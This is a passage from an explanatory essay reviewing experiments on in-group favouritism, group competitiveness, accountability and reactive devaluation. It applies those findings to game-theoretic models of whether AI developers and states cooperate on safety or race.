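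Generous participants gave their own team just as much in this version as in one where the common pool still paid 25 cents. Across both versions, participants kept an average of €4.04 of their €10, gave €2.94 to their team without harming the other team, gave €2.11 to everyone, and gave €0.91 to their team at the other team's expense. Favouritism may not be the only reason they gave more to their team than to everyone, because a euro for the team returned 50 cents to the giver and a euro for everyone returned at most 40. A player with no bias but some concern for her own money would also have leaned towards the team.

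The third experiment also measured the motive behind each theory. Participants' expectations of their teammates' giving explained about 29% of the variation in harmless giving to the team, while identification with the team explained about 2%. However, as in the Japanese experiment, participants reported their expectations after making their own choices.

### Generosity and bias are different things

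Most of these games have a blind spot. A person who keeps all her money gives nothing to insiders or outsiders, so she looks unbiased, although she might favour insiders as soon as doing so cost her nothing. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, therefore measured generosity and bias separately in five studies with 1,121 participants. They describe what a person wants with the formula

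*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

where *x* is her own money, *x*ᵢ is an insider's and *x*ₒ is an outsider's. The weights *α* and *γ* say how much a unit in the insider's or the outsider's hands is worth to her, compared with one in her own. A player who values a compatriot's unit at 0.6 and a foreigner's at 0.4 favours her group, because *γ* is smaller than *α*. She is not hostile, because *γ* is still above zero. A person with a negative *γ* would count an outsider's loss as a gain.

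To measure generosity, the researchers had each participant divide money between herself and an insider. To measure bias, they had her divide it between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for herself, much as the boys in Tajfel's experiments had done. In about 43% of the measurements, the participant was generous and treated the two groups roughly equally. In another 29%, she mostly looked after herself but favoured the insider when it cost her nothing, a combination that ordinary games tend to miss. In 14% she was generous and favoured insiders, and in 8% she was self-interested but even-handed. The remaining 6% or so covered every other combination, including everyone with the strongest bias against outsiders.

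Both measures helped to predict who would pay to hurt a rival group in tests with 193 fans of the German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 and 425 supporters of the two main American parties. The predictions were weak, though. Among the Americans, who could also choose to help their own side without harming the other, the model explained only 4% of the variation in payments to the harmful pool.

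The researchers wanted partly to test an evolutionary model by Choi and Bowles, in which generosity within the group and hostility to outsiders rise and fall together as conflict comes and goes. The pattern they found among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours, was less simple. In a border area, 54% of participants had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16% of those living several days' walk away. The people at the border were more generous to other Nyangatom but no more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Almost everyone in both places, 100 people out of 111, was moderately biased against that group.

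The last study found that the same person's bias varied with the out-group. The researchers showed 236 Americans five pairs of groups, including Christians and Muslims, Republicans and Democrats, and meat eaters and people who don't eat meat. Each participant divided money for the pairs she considered most and least in conflict. Participants were more biased in the high-conflict pair, but about equally generous to insiders in both. The difference in bias was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.14), but the Choi and Bowles model does not allow for it, because it gives each person a single attitude to all outsiders.

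This is another reason researchers can learn little about particular rivals from the 42-nation averages. An American who treats Swedes and Kenyans almost like compatriots might still treat a Chinese partner less favourably if she believes the United States and China are in conflict. To predict how officials will respond to a proposal from a specific rival, researchers would have to measure the officials' attitudes to that rival.

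### Fighting compatriots harder than foreigners

Contrary to their prediction, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* that people who cooperate more with insiders also compete more with them. The title borrows a term from biology for the behaviour of animals, such as banded mongooses and Eurasian beavers, that are more aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers.

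They used a contest between an attacker and a defender, who each receive 10 units and secretly decide how many to spend on the fight. Both lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, she also takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, each keeps what they did not spend. For example, if the attacker spends 4 and the defender 3, the attacker finishes with 13 units and the defender with none. If both spend 4, they finish with 6 each, compared with 10 each if neither had spent anything.

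In the largest study, 12,863 people in 51 countries played as both attacker and defender against one compatriot, 25 foreigners and one person of unknown nationality. They spent more against the compatriot in both roles, so they earned less. The effect was in the same direction in every country and was about as large as the usual effect of favouritism in cooperation. Participants also spent less against foreigners from more distant countries and from cultures less like their own.

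The follow-up studies make it unlikely that the result is explained entirely by a single compatriot standing out among 25 foreigners. In Kenya, 552 people each faced one member of their own ethnic group, one member of another and one stranger. They spent more on defence against their own group, but not significantly more on attack. A history of violence between the two groups, such as that between the Luo and the Kikuyu, made no difference. A preregistered replication with 401 people, representative of the British population, found the effect in both attack and defence.

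The effect has limits. Participants were no more likely to enter a fight with a compatriot than with a foreigner; only the amount they spent differed. In another task, where participants could choose whether to compete against a political ally or an opponent, they showed neither favouritism nor extra nastiness towards their own side. The researchers warn against extending the result to friends, families or small communities, because nations and ethnic groups consist mostly of strangers.

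The same population can trust compatriots more than foreigners and also fight them harder. In another British study, 400 people played the contest and a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Participants sent and returned more when the other player was British. They also spent more on attacking British opponents, but did not spend significantly more on defending against them. How much a person favoured compatriots in the trust game did not predict how much harder they fought them in the contest.

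The two tendencies also seem to have different sources. Participants who identified more strongly with their nation showed more favouritism in trust, as social identity theory would predict, but did not fight compatriots any harder. Those who felt they competed with compatriots for scarce resources fought them harder but showed no more favouritism in trust. This suggests that the effect arises because people compete for jobs, housing and status mostly with those around them. The evidence for this is mainly correlational so far. When the researchers offered players in artificial groups a personal bonus for earning the most in their group, this did not change how much they attacked others.

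Romano, Gross and De Dreu also counted individuals in the data from the 42 nations. They found that 48% gave more to compatriots than to others, 32% gave less and 20% gave both the same. More than half therefore did not favour compatriots, compared with about four in ten on the earlier bell-curve estimate, though chance probably inflates the new figure too.

Social identity theory and reciprocity theory both imply that people should compete with outsiders at least as hard as with insiders, so neither predicts a nasty neighbour effect. The finding also undermines the assumption that favouritism alone produces rivalry. How hard two parties compete may depend more on whether they want the same things than on whether they belong to the same group. Two AI companies in San Francisco want the same engineers, chips and customers, and their shared nationality may do little to restrain them.

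Competition can still lead people to harm outsiders. In the experiment with artificial groups, players took more money from higher-earning outsiders than from insiders who had also earned more than them. De Dreu and colleagues' review describes other experiments in which people attacked an out-group first, mainly out of fear of being attacked rather than spite. Groups also became more aggressive when chance events could destroy their resources. A government that believes a rival's AI could soon threaten it is in a situation more like these experiments than a ten-unit game with an anonymous foreigner.

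## Do groups and their representatives cooperate less than individuals do?

Most participants in the experiments so far decided alone and answered to nobody. A company or government works out its position in meetings, then sends a representative who must defend it and answer to colleagues afterwards. Psychologists have tested what difference this makes by having groups play against groups and individuals against individuals, usually in a prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect.

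The discontinuity effect measures the added effect of acting as part of a group, rather than in-group favouritism, because the individuals in these comparisons also play against a stranger. An official who is slightly wary of foreigners when she decides alone may become even warier as a member of a delegation.

### Fear, greed and anonymity

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why groups cooperate less than individuals do, including fear of the other group, greed that members encourage in one another, and a lack of personal identifiability. Suppose three engineers at an AI company are deciding whether to tell a rival about a flaw that affects both companies' models, while three engineers at the rival face the same decision. One engineer at the first company warns that the rival will take the information and offer nothing back. Another points out how useful it would be to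 receive the rival's warning without sending one. She might be ashamed to treat a friend that way, but here she can present it as loyalty to her colleagues. If the rival complains later, it will blame the company and not any of the three by name.

The 2003 review focused on fear and greed. The gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent respond in kind, when group members decided separately instead of jointly, when the players could not talk freely, and when the conflict of interest was mild. Because the experiments also differed in other ways, these patterns are weaker evidence of cause than a single experiment that assigned each condition at random.

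The gap in cooperation between groups and individuals was larger against an opponent who always cooperated than against one who responded in kind. A group has little to fear from an opponent who always cooperates, so the groups were probably acting out of greed, taking advantage of generosity that individuals were more reluctant to exploit. Responding in kind makes cheating less profitable, and it also reassures a cautious player that cooperation will be returned.

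Talking usually helps people cooperate, but it seems to help individuals more than groups. Groups are slower to believe the other side's promises and more willing to take advantage of the ones they do believe. A meeting between two delegations may therefore achieve less than a conversation between two of their members.

The conflict of interest in the ten-unit game would be milder if the experimenters multiplied gifts by five instead of doubling them. Keeping would still gain a player 10 units, but mutual cooperation would leave each player 40 units better off, rather than 10. Given the review's findings, groups should behave more like individuals in this second game than in the first. Some safety measures resemble the second game, such as two companies warning each other of a flaw that could disable both their systems. A limit on building more capable models may be closer to the first, if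 a short lead is valuable.

Discussion within a group can also make it more competitive than its members were beforehand. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes an experiment in which people first chose privately how to play a prisoner's dilemma and then had to agree on a choice in groups of three. When two of the three had wanted to compete, the group competed 91% of the time, but when two had wanted to cooperate, the group cooperated only 48% of the time.

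This asymmetry can make a group more competitive than its average member, even if no one started out especially hostile. Suppose 30% of people privately prefer to compete, and people are randomly sorted into groups of three. If every group decided by majority vote, about 22% of groups would compete. If groups instead followed the pattern in that experiment, and unanimous groups always kept to their choice, about 43% would compete.

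### Answering to one's own side

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart expected people to compete harder when they have to answer to their own teammates for their choices. If people compete harder in groups because they can hide there, accountability should instead restrain them. The researchers tested this with 236 female undergraduates at the University of Southampton, who sat in separate cubicles and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Some played for themselves, while others belonged to groups of three whose members expected to share their earnings equally. Before deciding, each player spoke to her opponent for a minute over a video link.

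The experimenters told half the players that they would later meet the two people on their own side of the room to discuss what they had chosen. They told the other half that their choices would stay anonymous. The share who chose to compete was:

| | Playing for herself | Playing for a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice stays private** | 17% | 26% |
| **Must discuss it with her own side** | 14% | 50% |

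Accountability nearly doubled competition between members of different groups but did not significantly change competition between individuals. The gap between groups and individuals was a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.9 when players were accountable and 0.25 when they were not. These sizes are uncertain because the widening of the gap was only just significant (*p* = 0.041) and the sample was narrow. Players saw and heard their opponents in every version, so anonymity cannot explain why the accountable groups competed so much.

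A better explanation may be that players in groups competed because they thought their teammates wanted them to. Among accountable players, 55% of those in groups believed that the others on their side wanted them to compete, compared with 14% of those playing for themselves. Players in groups held this belief almost as often when their choices were private, but then it did not significantly predict what they did. In the researchers' statistical model, this belief accounts for about half of the gap among accountable players. However, the researchers asked about it after the players had chosen, so some players may have justified their own choice by assuming that their teammates wanted it.

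Players in groups whose choices were private also overestimated how many of their teammates would compete. They guessed about 57%, but only 26% of players in that condition did. A representative who makes the same mistake could take a hard line to please colleagues who would have accepted a softer one.

Something similar happens in foreign policy. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the error mainly to stereotypes of the public, not to elites assuming that others share their views. The result suggests that officials who cite public opinion as a reason to stay out of an international agreement may be misjudging that opinion. It does not prove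 that Americans want more cooperation with rivals, because someone who wants an active foreign policy may want to confront them.

In earlier experiments, leaders who had to answer to their group made more competitive choices in a prisoner's dilemma than leaders who did not, as Wildschut, van Horen and Hart report. In bargaining experiments, accountable representatives conceded less, used more contentious tactics and were less likely to reach agreement. They often assumed that their side expected them to be tough. This is a more serious problem for safety agreements than the general competitiveness of groups, because almost anyone with the authority to sign one is accountable to somebody.

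Accountability can also reduce favouritism. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites minimal-group experiments in which students favoured their own group less after being warned that they would have to justify their decisions. The effect probably depends on the audience, because a student needs a reason that sounds fair when explaining an unequal split to someone outside her group, but one that sounds loyal when explaining it to her teammates.

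The audience's values may also matter. Gelfand and Realo (1999) found that, among people negotiating for a group, accountability made individualists (who think of themselves mainly as independent people) more competitive and collectivists (who think of themselves mainly as members of a group) more cooperative. One reading is that accountability strengthens the conduct a representative believes her group approves of. If so, a delegate whose ministry will judge her on whether she brings home an agreement could become more flexible under scrutiny. But Wildschut, van Horen and Hart point out that Gelfand and Realo's bargaining tasks differed from a prisoner's dilemma, so the finding may not hold there.

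### The same proposal from the other side

People may also rate a representative's proposal lower simply because it came from the other side, an effect called reactive devaluation. The psychologist Lee Ross, who studied it with Constance Stillinger and others, described it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

In a 1986 study, researchers asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. They kept the terms the same but attributed the plan to different sources. When they attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

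The analysts serve as a neutral baseline, like the third group in the Bangkok experiment. Compared with attributing the plan to them, naming Reagan raised approval by 10 percentage points and naming Gorbachev lowered it by 36, so most of the difference came from distrust of the rival rather than preference for one's own side. In the games, by contrast, people seldom paid to harm outsiders. But a pedestrian who calls a Soviet plan unfair gives up no money, and she may sincerely believe that she is protecting her country.

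*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect with real proposals during a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a peace plan that their own government had written less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of one plan or one public.

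The second study also showed that people can distrust a proposal because it comes from political opponents in their own country. The Israeli government at the time was dovish, meaning it favoured compromise. Jewish hawks, who opposed compromise, thought a proposal attributed to that government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. So did Israeli Arabs, but Jewish doves did not. If a president wins good terms on AI from a foreign rival, opponents at home may distrust the terms because of who negotiated them.

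It can be rational to consider who wrote a proposal. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than a pedestrian in California did, and he was unlikely to offer a plan he expected to hurt his country. If the plan left important terms open, his authorship was evidence about how the Soviet government would interpret them. Similarly, if a rival state proposes that AI developers report every "serious incident" but does not define the term, an official has good reason to ask whether the rival intends to report much itself. She has less reason for suspicion if the text defines an incident precisely and lets her inspectors check the reports.

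But this reasoning can easily go too far. A plan is probably good for an author who approves of it, but that counts against the plan only to the extent that one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides can benefit from cutting nuclear weapons or avoiding an AI accident. Someone who assumes that anything a rival wants must be harmful will reject these bargains. The Bay Area study measured only people's ratings, not what they inferred from the author's name, so we can't tell how much of the 36-point drop was sensible caution and how much was this error.

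People may also interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. An Israeli reading a ceasefire proposal, for instance, might take "security arrangements" to mean Israeli patrols if the Israeli government wrote it and limits on Israeli patrols if the Palestinians did. Maoz and colleagues examined such differences in a third study. If they are part of the cause, negotiators could reduce the problem by writing more precise terms, although this would also leave each side less room to present the text as a success at home.

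The participants in all these studies were members of the public, who had no power to accept or reject the plan and could not question its author. The studies are therefore better evidence that authorship affects how people receive an agreement than of how negotiators judge one another's drafts. Survey researchers have since run similar tests with proposals on AI, but also mostly with the public.

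### Leaders, experts and the public

Experienced negotiators might be less prone to such reactions. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined this in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), using 26 studies that had each run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary citizens. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer compared how much each experimental change, such as a different wording or a new piece of information, affected the two groups.

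Their reactions differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%). With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, and only 19 (about 12%) remained significant after a correction for this. Kertzer concluded that elites and the public usually respond to such changes in much the same way.

That conclusion is weaker than it appears, because even a large difference between how officials and citizens react can fail to reach statistical significance in a small sample. If researchers split 50 officials into two halves and show each half a different version of a proposal, the gap in support between the halves has a margin of error of up to about 28 percentage points.

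Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 comparisons that did not test a real political treatment and combined others that measured nearly the same thing. The share of significant differences rose to 23% after correction, which still supports Kertzer's broad claim. But they also found that few of the experimental changes had affected anyone. If a new wording affects neither elites nor the public, their reactions will match, but this is little evidence about whether they think alike.

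Guntermann and Lenz found more frequent differences when they looked only at experiments in which the treatment had a significant effect. Elites and the public differed in 12 of the 28 cases (43%) where it significantly affected the public, and in 19 of the 30 (63%) where it significantly affected elites. These figures probably exaggerate the true frequency. Selecting cases in which elites reacted strongly also selects cases in which chance inflated their reaction, which widens the apparent gap with the public. There are also too few cases to settle the question, but there are enough to rule out Kertzer's 12% as a good estimate of how often leaders and citizens really differ.

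Guntermann and Lenz separated out the experiments on well-established psychological biases, which they expected to affect both elites and the public. These experiments are more informative about bias than the replication's overall total. Their figures imply that the two groups differed significantly in only 5 of these 24 comparisons, compared with 27 of the other 66, before any correction for chance. Leaders may therefore make similar errors of judgement to citizens even if they disagree with them about many things. Not all of these biases concern groups, so this is only indirect evidence about favouritism.

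Kertzer also compared the foreign policy attitudes of elites and the public, using 1,504 matched questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences between them. Much of the gap between leaders and citizens therefore seems to come from who becomes a leader rather than from what holding office does to people.

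Experiments on party loyalty have had similar results. *Elitism versus Populism* reports little difference between American politicians and the public in their willingness to accept undemocratic measures that help their own party. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in competitive districts and those who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Close contests seem to have increased politicians' favouritism towards their own party.

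### Negotiating teams and company boards

A delegation to talks on AI safety has several features that made groups more competitive in the laboratory. Its members prepare their position together, share in the result, and report to people who may suspect them of giving too much away. These features are reason to expect the delegation to bargain harder than its members would as private individuals. These experiments can't show how much harder, because the Southampton students played only once, with a pound or so at stake, while diplomats may meet the same counterparts for years.

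The experiments could be too pessimistic about groups that deal with each other repeatedly. If each side can see whether the other has reported its incidents or tested its models, it can respond in kind, and being able to do so was one of the conditions under which groups behaved more like individuals. But a government cannot rely on punishing a rival in the next round if it expects the rival to gain a permanent lead by cheating once. Formal models of AI races cover this problem in more detail.

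Delegations also answer to more than one audience. The players in Southampton each had two teammates and could only guess what they wanted. A national delegation might report to a defence ministry that fears falling behind, a safety institute that wants access to foreign test results and a finance minister who wants to avoid both delay and an accident. Answering to them could make the delegation more or less willing to compromise, depending on which of them controls its instructions and whether the delegates understand what each would accept.

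Company boards also differ in that directors in many countries have a legal duty to act in the company's interests. A board that refuses to delay a product while its competitors keep selling may only be fulfilling that duty. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart acknowledge that even in the laboratory, it can be simply rational for a player to serve teammates who share her earnings and will judge her choice.

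The figures on group discussion do not apply directly to boards either. A board has more than three members, a chair who controls the agenda, and lawyers and outside directors who may question a competitive plan as readily as a cooperative one. But directors could check for the same asymmetry in their own meetings by each writing down their view of a proposed safety commitment before discussing it. The board would then at least know whether a majority had favoured the commitment before the discussion and turned against it during the discussion.

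## How could a moderate bias stop an agreement or speed up a race?

People often expect only ten or fifteen percentage points more cooperation from insiders than from outsiders, but even a bias that small can stop an agreement on AI. In an assurance game, a party should hold back only if its trust in the other side reaches a certain level. A small bias can therefore decide the outcome, but only when trust is already close to that level. Favouritism can also do damage without affecting trust, because the more a developer minds a rival winning, the bigger the risks it will take to prevent it.

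### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose two AI developers have each promised to hold back a powerful new model until outside evaluators have tested it. Neither can see whether the other is keeping the promise. In this assurance game, a developer's payoff is highest if both hold back (*R*), lower if it races alone (*T*), lower still if both race (*P*), and lowest if it holds back alone (*S*).

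Let *q* be the probability that the other developer holds back. Holding back then pays *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, and racing pays *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

*q* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. *P* − *S* is what a developer loses by holding back when the other races, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by holding back when the other does the same. The threshold rises as the loss from misplaced trust grows.

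Here is an example with invented payoffs:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

The threshold is 4 / (4 + 3), or about 0.57. Suppose a developer thinks an insider will hold back with probability 0.62 and an outsider with probability 0.52. With the insider, it expects 6.20 from holding back and 5.86 from racing, so it holds back. With the outsider, it expects 5.20 from holding back and 5.56 from racing, so it races. If the other side reasons in the same way, two insiders get 10 each, while two outsiders get only 4 each because their trust in each other is ten percentage points lower.

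These numbers are only illustrative, and real developers and states may have very different payoffs. But the gap in trust is realistic, since the Japanese experiment by Imagawa and colleagues found a gap of 14 points.

One biased party is enough to stop the agreement. Suppose the first developer is unbiased and trusts the outsider at 0.62, but learns that the outsider trusts it at only 0.52. The first developer can work out that the outsider will race, so it should race too. Even a false rumour that the other side is biased could have this effect.

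Verification can help without making anyone less biased. If inspectors catch a breach early, the developer that held back can resume work before it has fallen far behind. Suppose this raises *S* from 0 to 2. The threshold then drops to 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.40, and the developer now holds back with the outsider as well, although it still trusts the outsider less.

Early detection also leaves a cheat with a smaller lead, which lowers *T*. If *T* falls from 7 to 5 as well, the threshold drops to 0.29. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this effect in its model of an agreement between two states. The state that breaks the agreement first has little more than an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival finds out quickly, but may have a much better chance if it builds a lead in secret.

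### When the bias makes no difference

In the original example, a developer that trusts insiders at 0.90 and outsiders at 0.80 will hold back with both, and one that trusts them at 0.40 and 0.30 will race against both. The bias is still ten points in each case, but it doesn't change what the developer does.

In Imagawa and colleagues' game, the threshold for cooperating was 50%, and players' average expectation that outsiders would cooperate was 67%. A player with average expectations who cared only about money would therefore have cooperated with both groups. The favouritism probably came from players who expected less of outsiders or who cared about something besides money.

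Trust is also irrelevant in a true prisoner's dilemma. If *T* rises from 7 to 12 in the example, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. The formula then gives a threshold of 4 / (4 − 2), or 2, which no probability can reach. Two unbiased developers would still race, so removing favouritism would not prevent the race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the difference between the two games. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the economic and military work that now needs human thought. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

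A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before *c* is subtracted. If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, and with these payoffs the trust threshold is the gain divided by *c*. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12. If *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, the threshold is 0.60, and if *c* is 40, it is 0.30. Countries that see a greater common danger (a larger *c*) can thus cooperate with less trust.

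Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that racing is the better choice for each developer whatever the others do, and that AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were. Dasdan relies partly on the rapid growth in drone production during the war between Russia and Ukraine, but countries already at war are weak evidence of how rivals at peace would behave. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it risks a great-power war and a loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game.

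*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If losing control of AI would be as bad as winning the race would be good, the probability of disaster has to exceed 50%. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. So the disagreement over which game describes the race is mostly about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. Leaders will act on their own estimates, which favouritism could also influence. A leader who is confident that her own country's engineers would keep control of a powerful AI may see a prisoner's dilemma where a neutral observer would see an assurance game.

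### Enmity in the 2013 racing model

In the games above, each party either holds back or races, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

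Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Favouritism could raise *e*, but so could commercial interest. A firm that would earn nothing if a competitor won may have an enmity of 1 without disliking anyone.

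The effect of enmity is easiest to follow when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the next, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it nearly a 50% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success. That is worth only as much to it as a 40% chance of success, so it overtakes.

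To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6, the level at which overtaking and conceding are each worth 0.3 to the follower. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1, meaning that the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as dropping all precautions:

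| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team's capability, not even its own** | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| **Only its own capability** | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| **Every team's capability** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity in every row, and even a moderate increase in enmity can matter. With two teams, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk from 0% to 17% in the top row, from 56% to 58% in the middle row and from 42% to 48% in the bottom row.

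Extra teams also increase the risk in this table, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

More surprisingly, teams in the model that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because they never discover that a rival is close behind. But these teams have no agreement to keep, so the model cannot show what happens when teams learn whether a rival is keeping one, as in the verification example above. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether developers should share test results or incident reports.

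The model has other limits. Each team has the same enmity towards all the others, whether a rival is in the next street or in a hostile country, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest letting this vary. Teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other over time. The team with the best score always wins, however small its advantage. At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory, an assumption many people would reject if the disaster were human extinction.

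### What later models changed

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relaxed two of these assumptions. In their model, a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a losing team's carelessness can also cause a disaster. The 2013 result that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge held only when small leads were highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge was often safer, because many teams learned that they were too far apart for competing to be worthwhile. The 2013 result about enmity held more broadly. Enmity raised the risk whatever the teams knew, and raised it more when small leads were more decisive.

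*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race, and replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Several things raise *W*, including hostility between the countries and how quickly the winner could gain a military advantage.

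Over a wide range of values, their model produces an assurance game, which they call the world of Trust. Suppose that two countries are equally capable, technological uncertainty is low, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. The model's payoffs then imply that the trust threshold, the amount of trust a pause requires, is about 0.79 when *W* is 1 and about 0.42 when *W* is 0.7. So if favouritism makes a country more hostile to its rival, it can raise this threshold while also reducing the trust available.

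Roussel and colleagues conclude that growing concern about AI may be making a moratorium more realistic. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, and their evidence for this conclusion is mostly open letters, polls and summits. The model does not depend on that evidence, but it treats each country as a single player that moves once, so it leaves out domestic politics and the chance to respond to what a rival does.

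Developers may race hard without any hostility. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that care about the commercial prize and their own survival, and it includes no enmity between them. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months, with a probability of about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves.

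Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, although this share depends on the assumptions. The rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing all favouritism would leave both problems in place.

Gan also found that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In their model, firms in a large enough market will race even though they would expect to lose from achieving AGI. Both studies support the 2013 finding that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

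Gan's result on sharing information looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result. If every lab in Gan's model immediately publishes its research findings, all the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' work, whereas Gan's labs can, so no lab can get ahead by racing.

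Expectations can also decide the outcome in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk a disaster when the more capable one gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and constant racing by both is no longer stable. At intermediate levels, either pattern can be stable, and firms that start level would both be better off keeping pace with safety research. In that range, whether the leader slows down depends on how it expects its rival to respond.

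In one numerical example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival were willing to slow down too, the same slowdown would lead to permanently safe development. A firm that thinks slightly worse of a foreign rival than of a domestic one could give up that outcome to avoid the 1.5% loss.

Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that can hide new models from each other for a time. At intermediate risk, these firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This supports the earlier point that quick detection can make up for a lack of trust. When the risk is high enough, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

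### A race with real players

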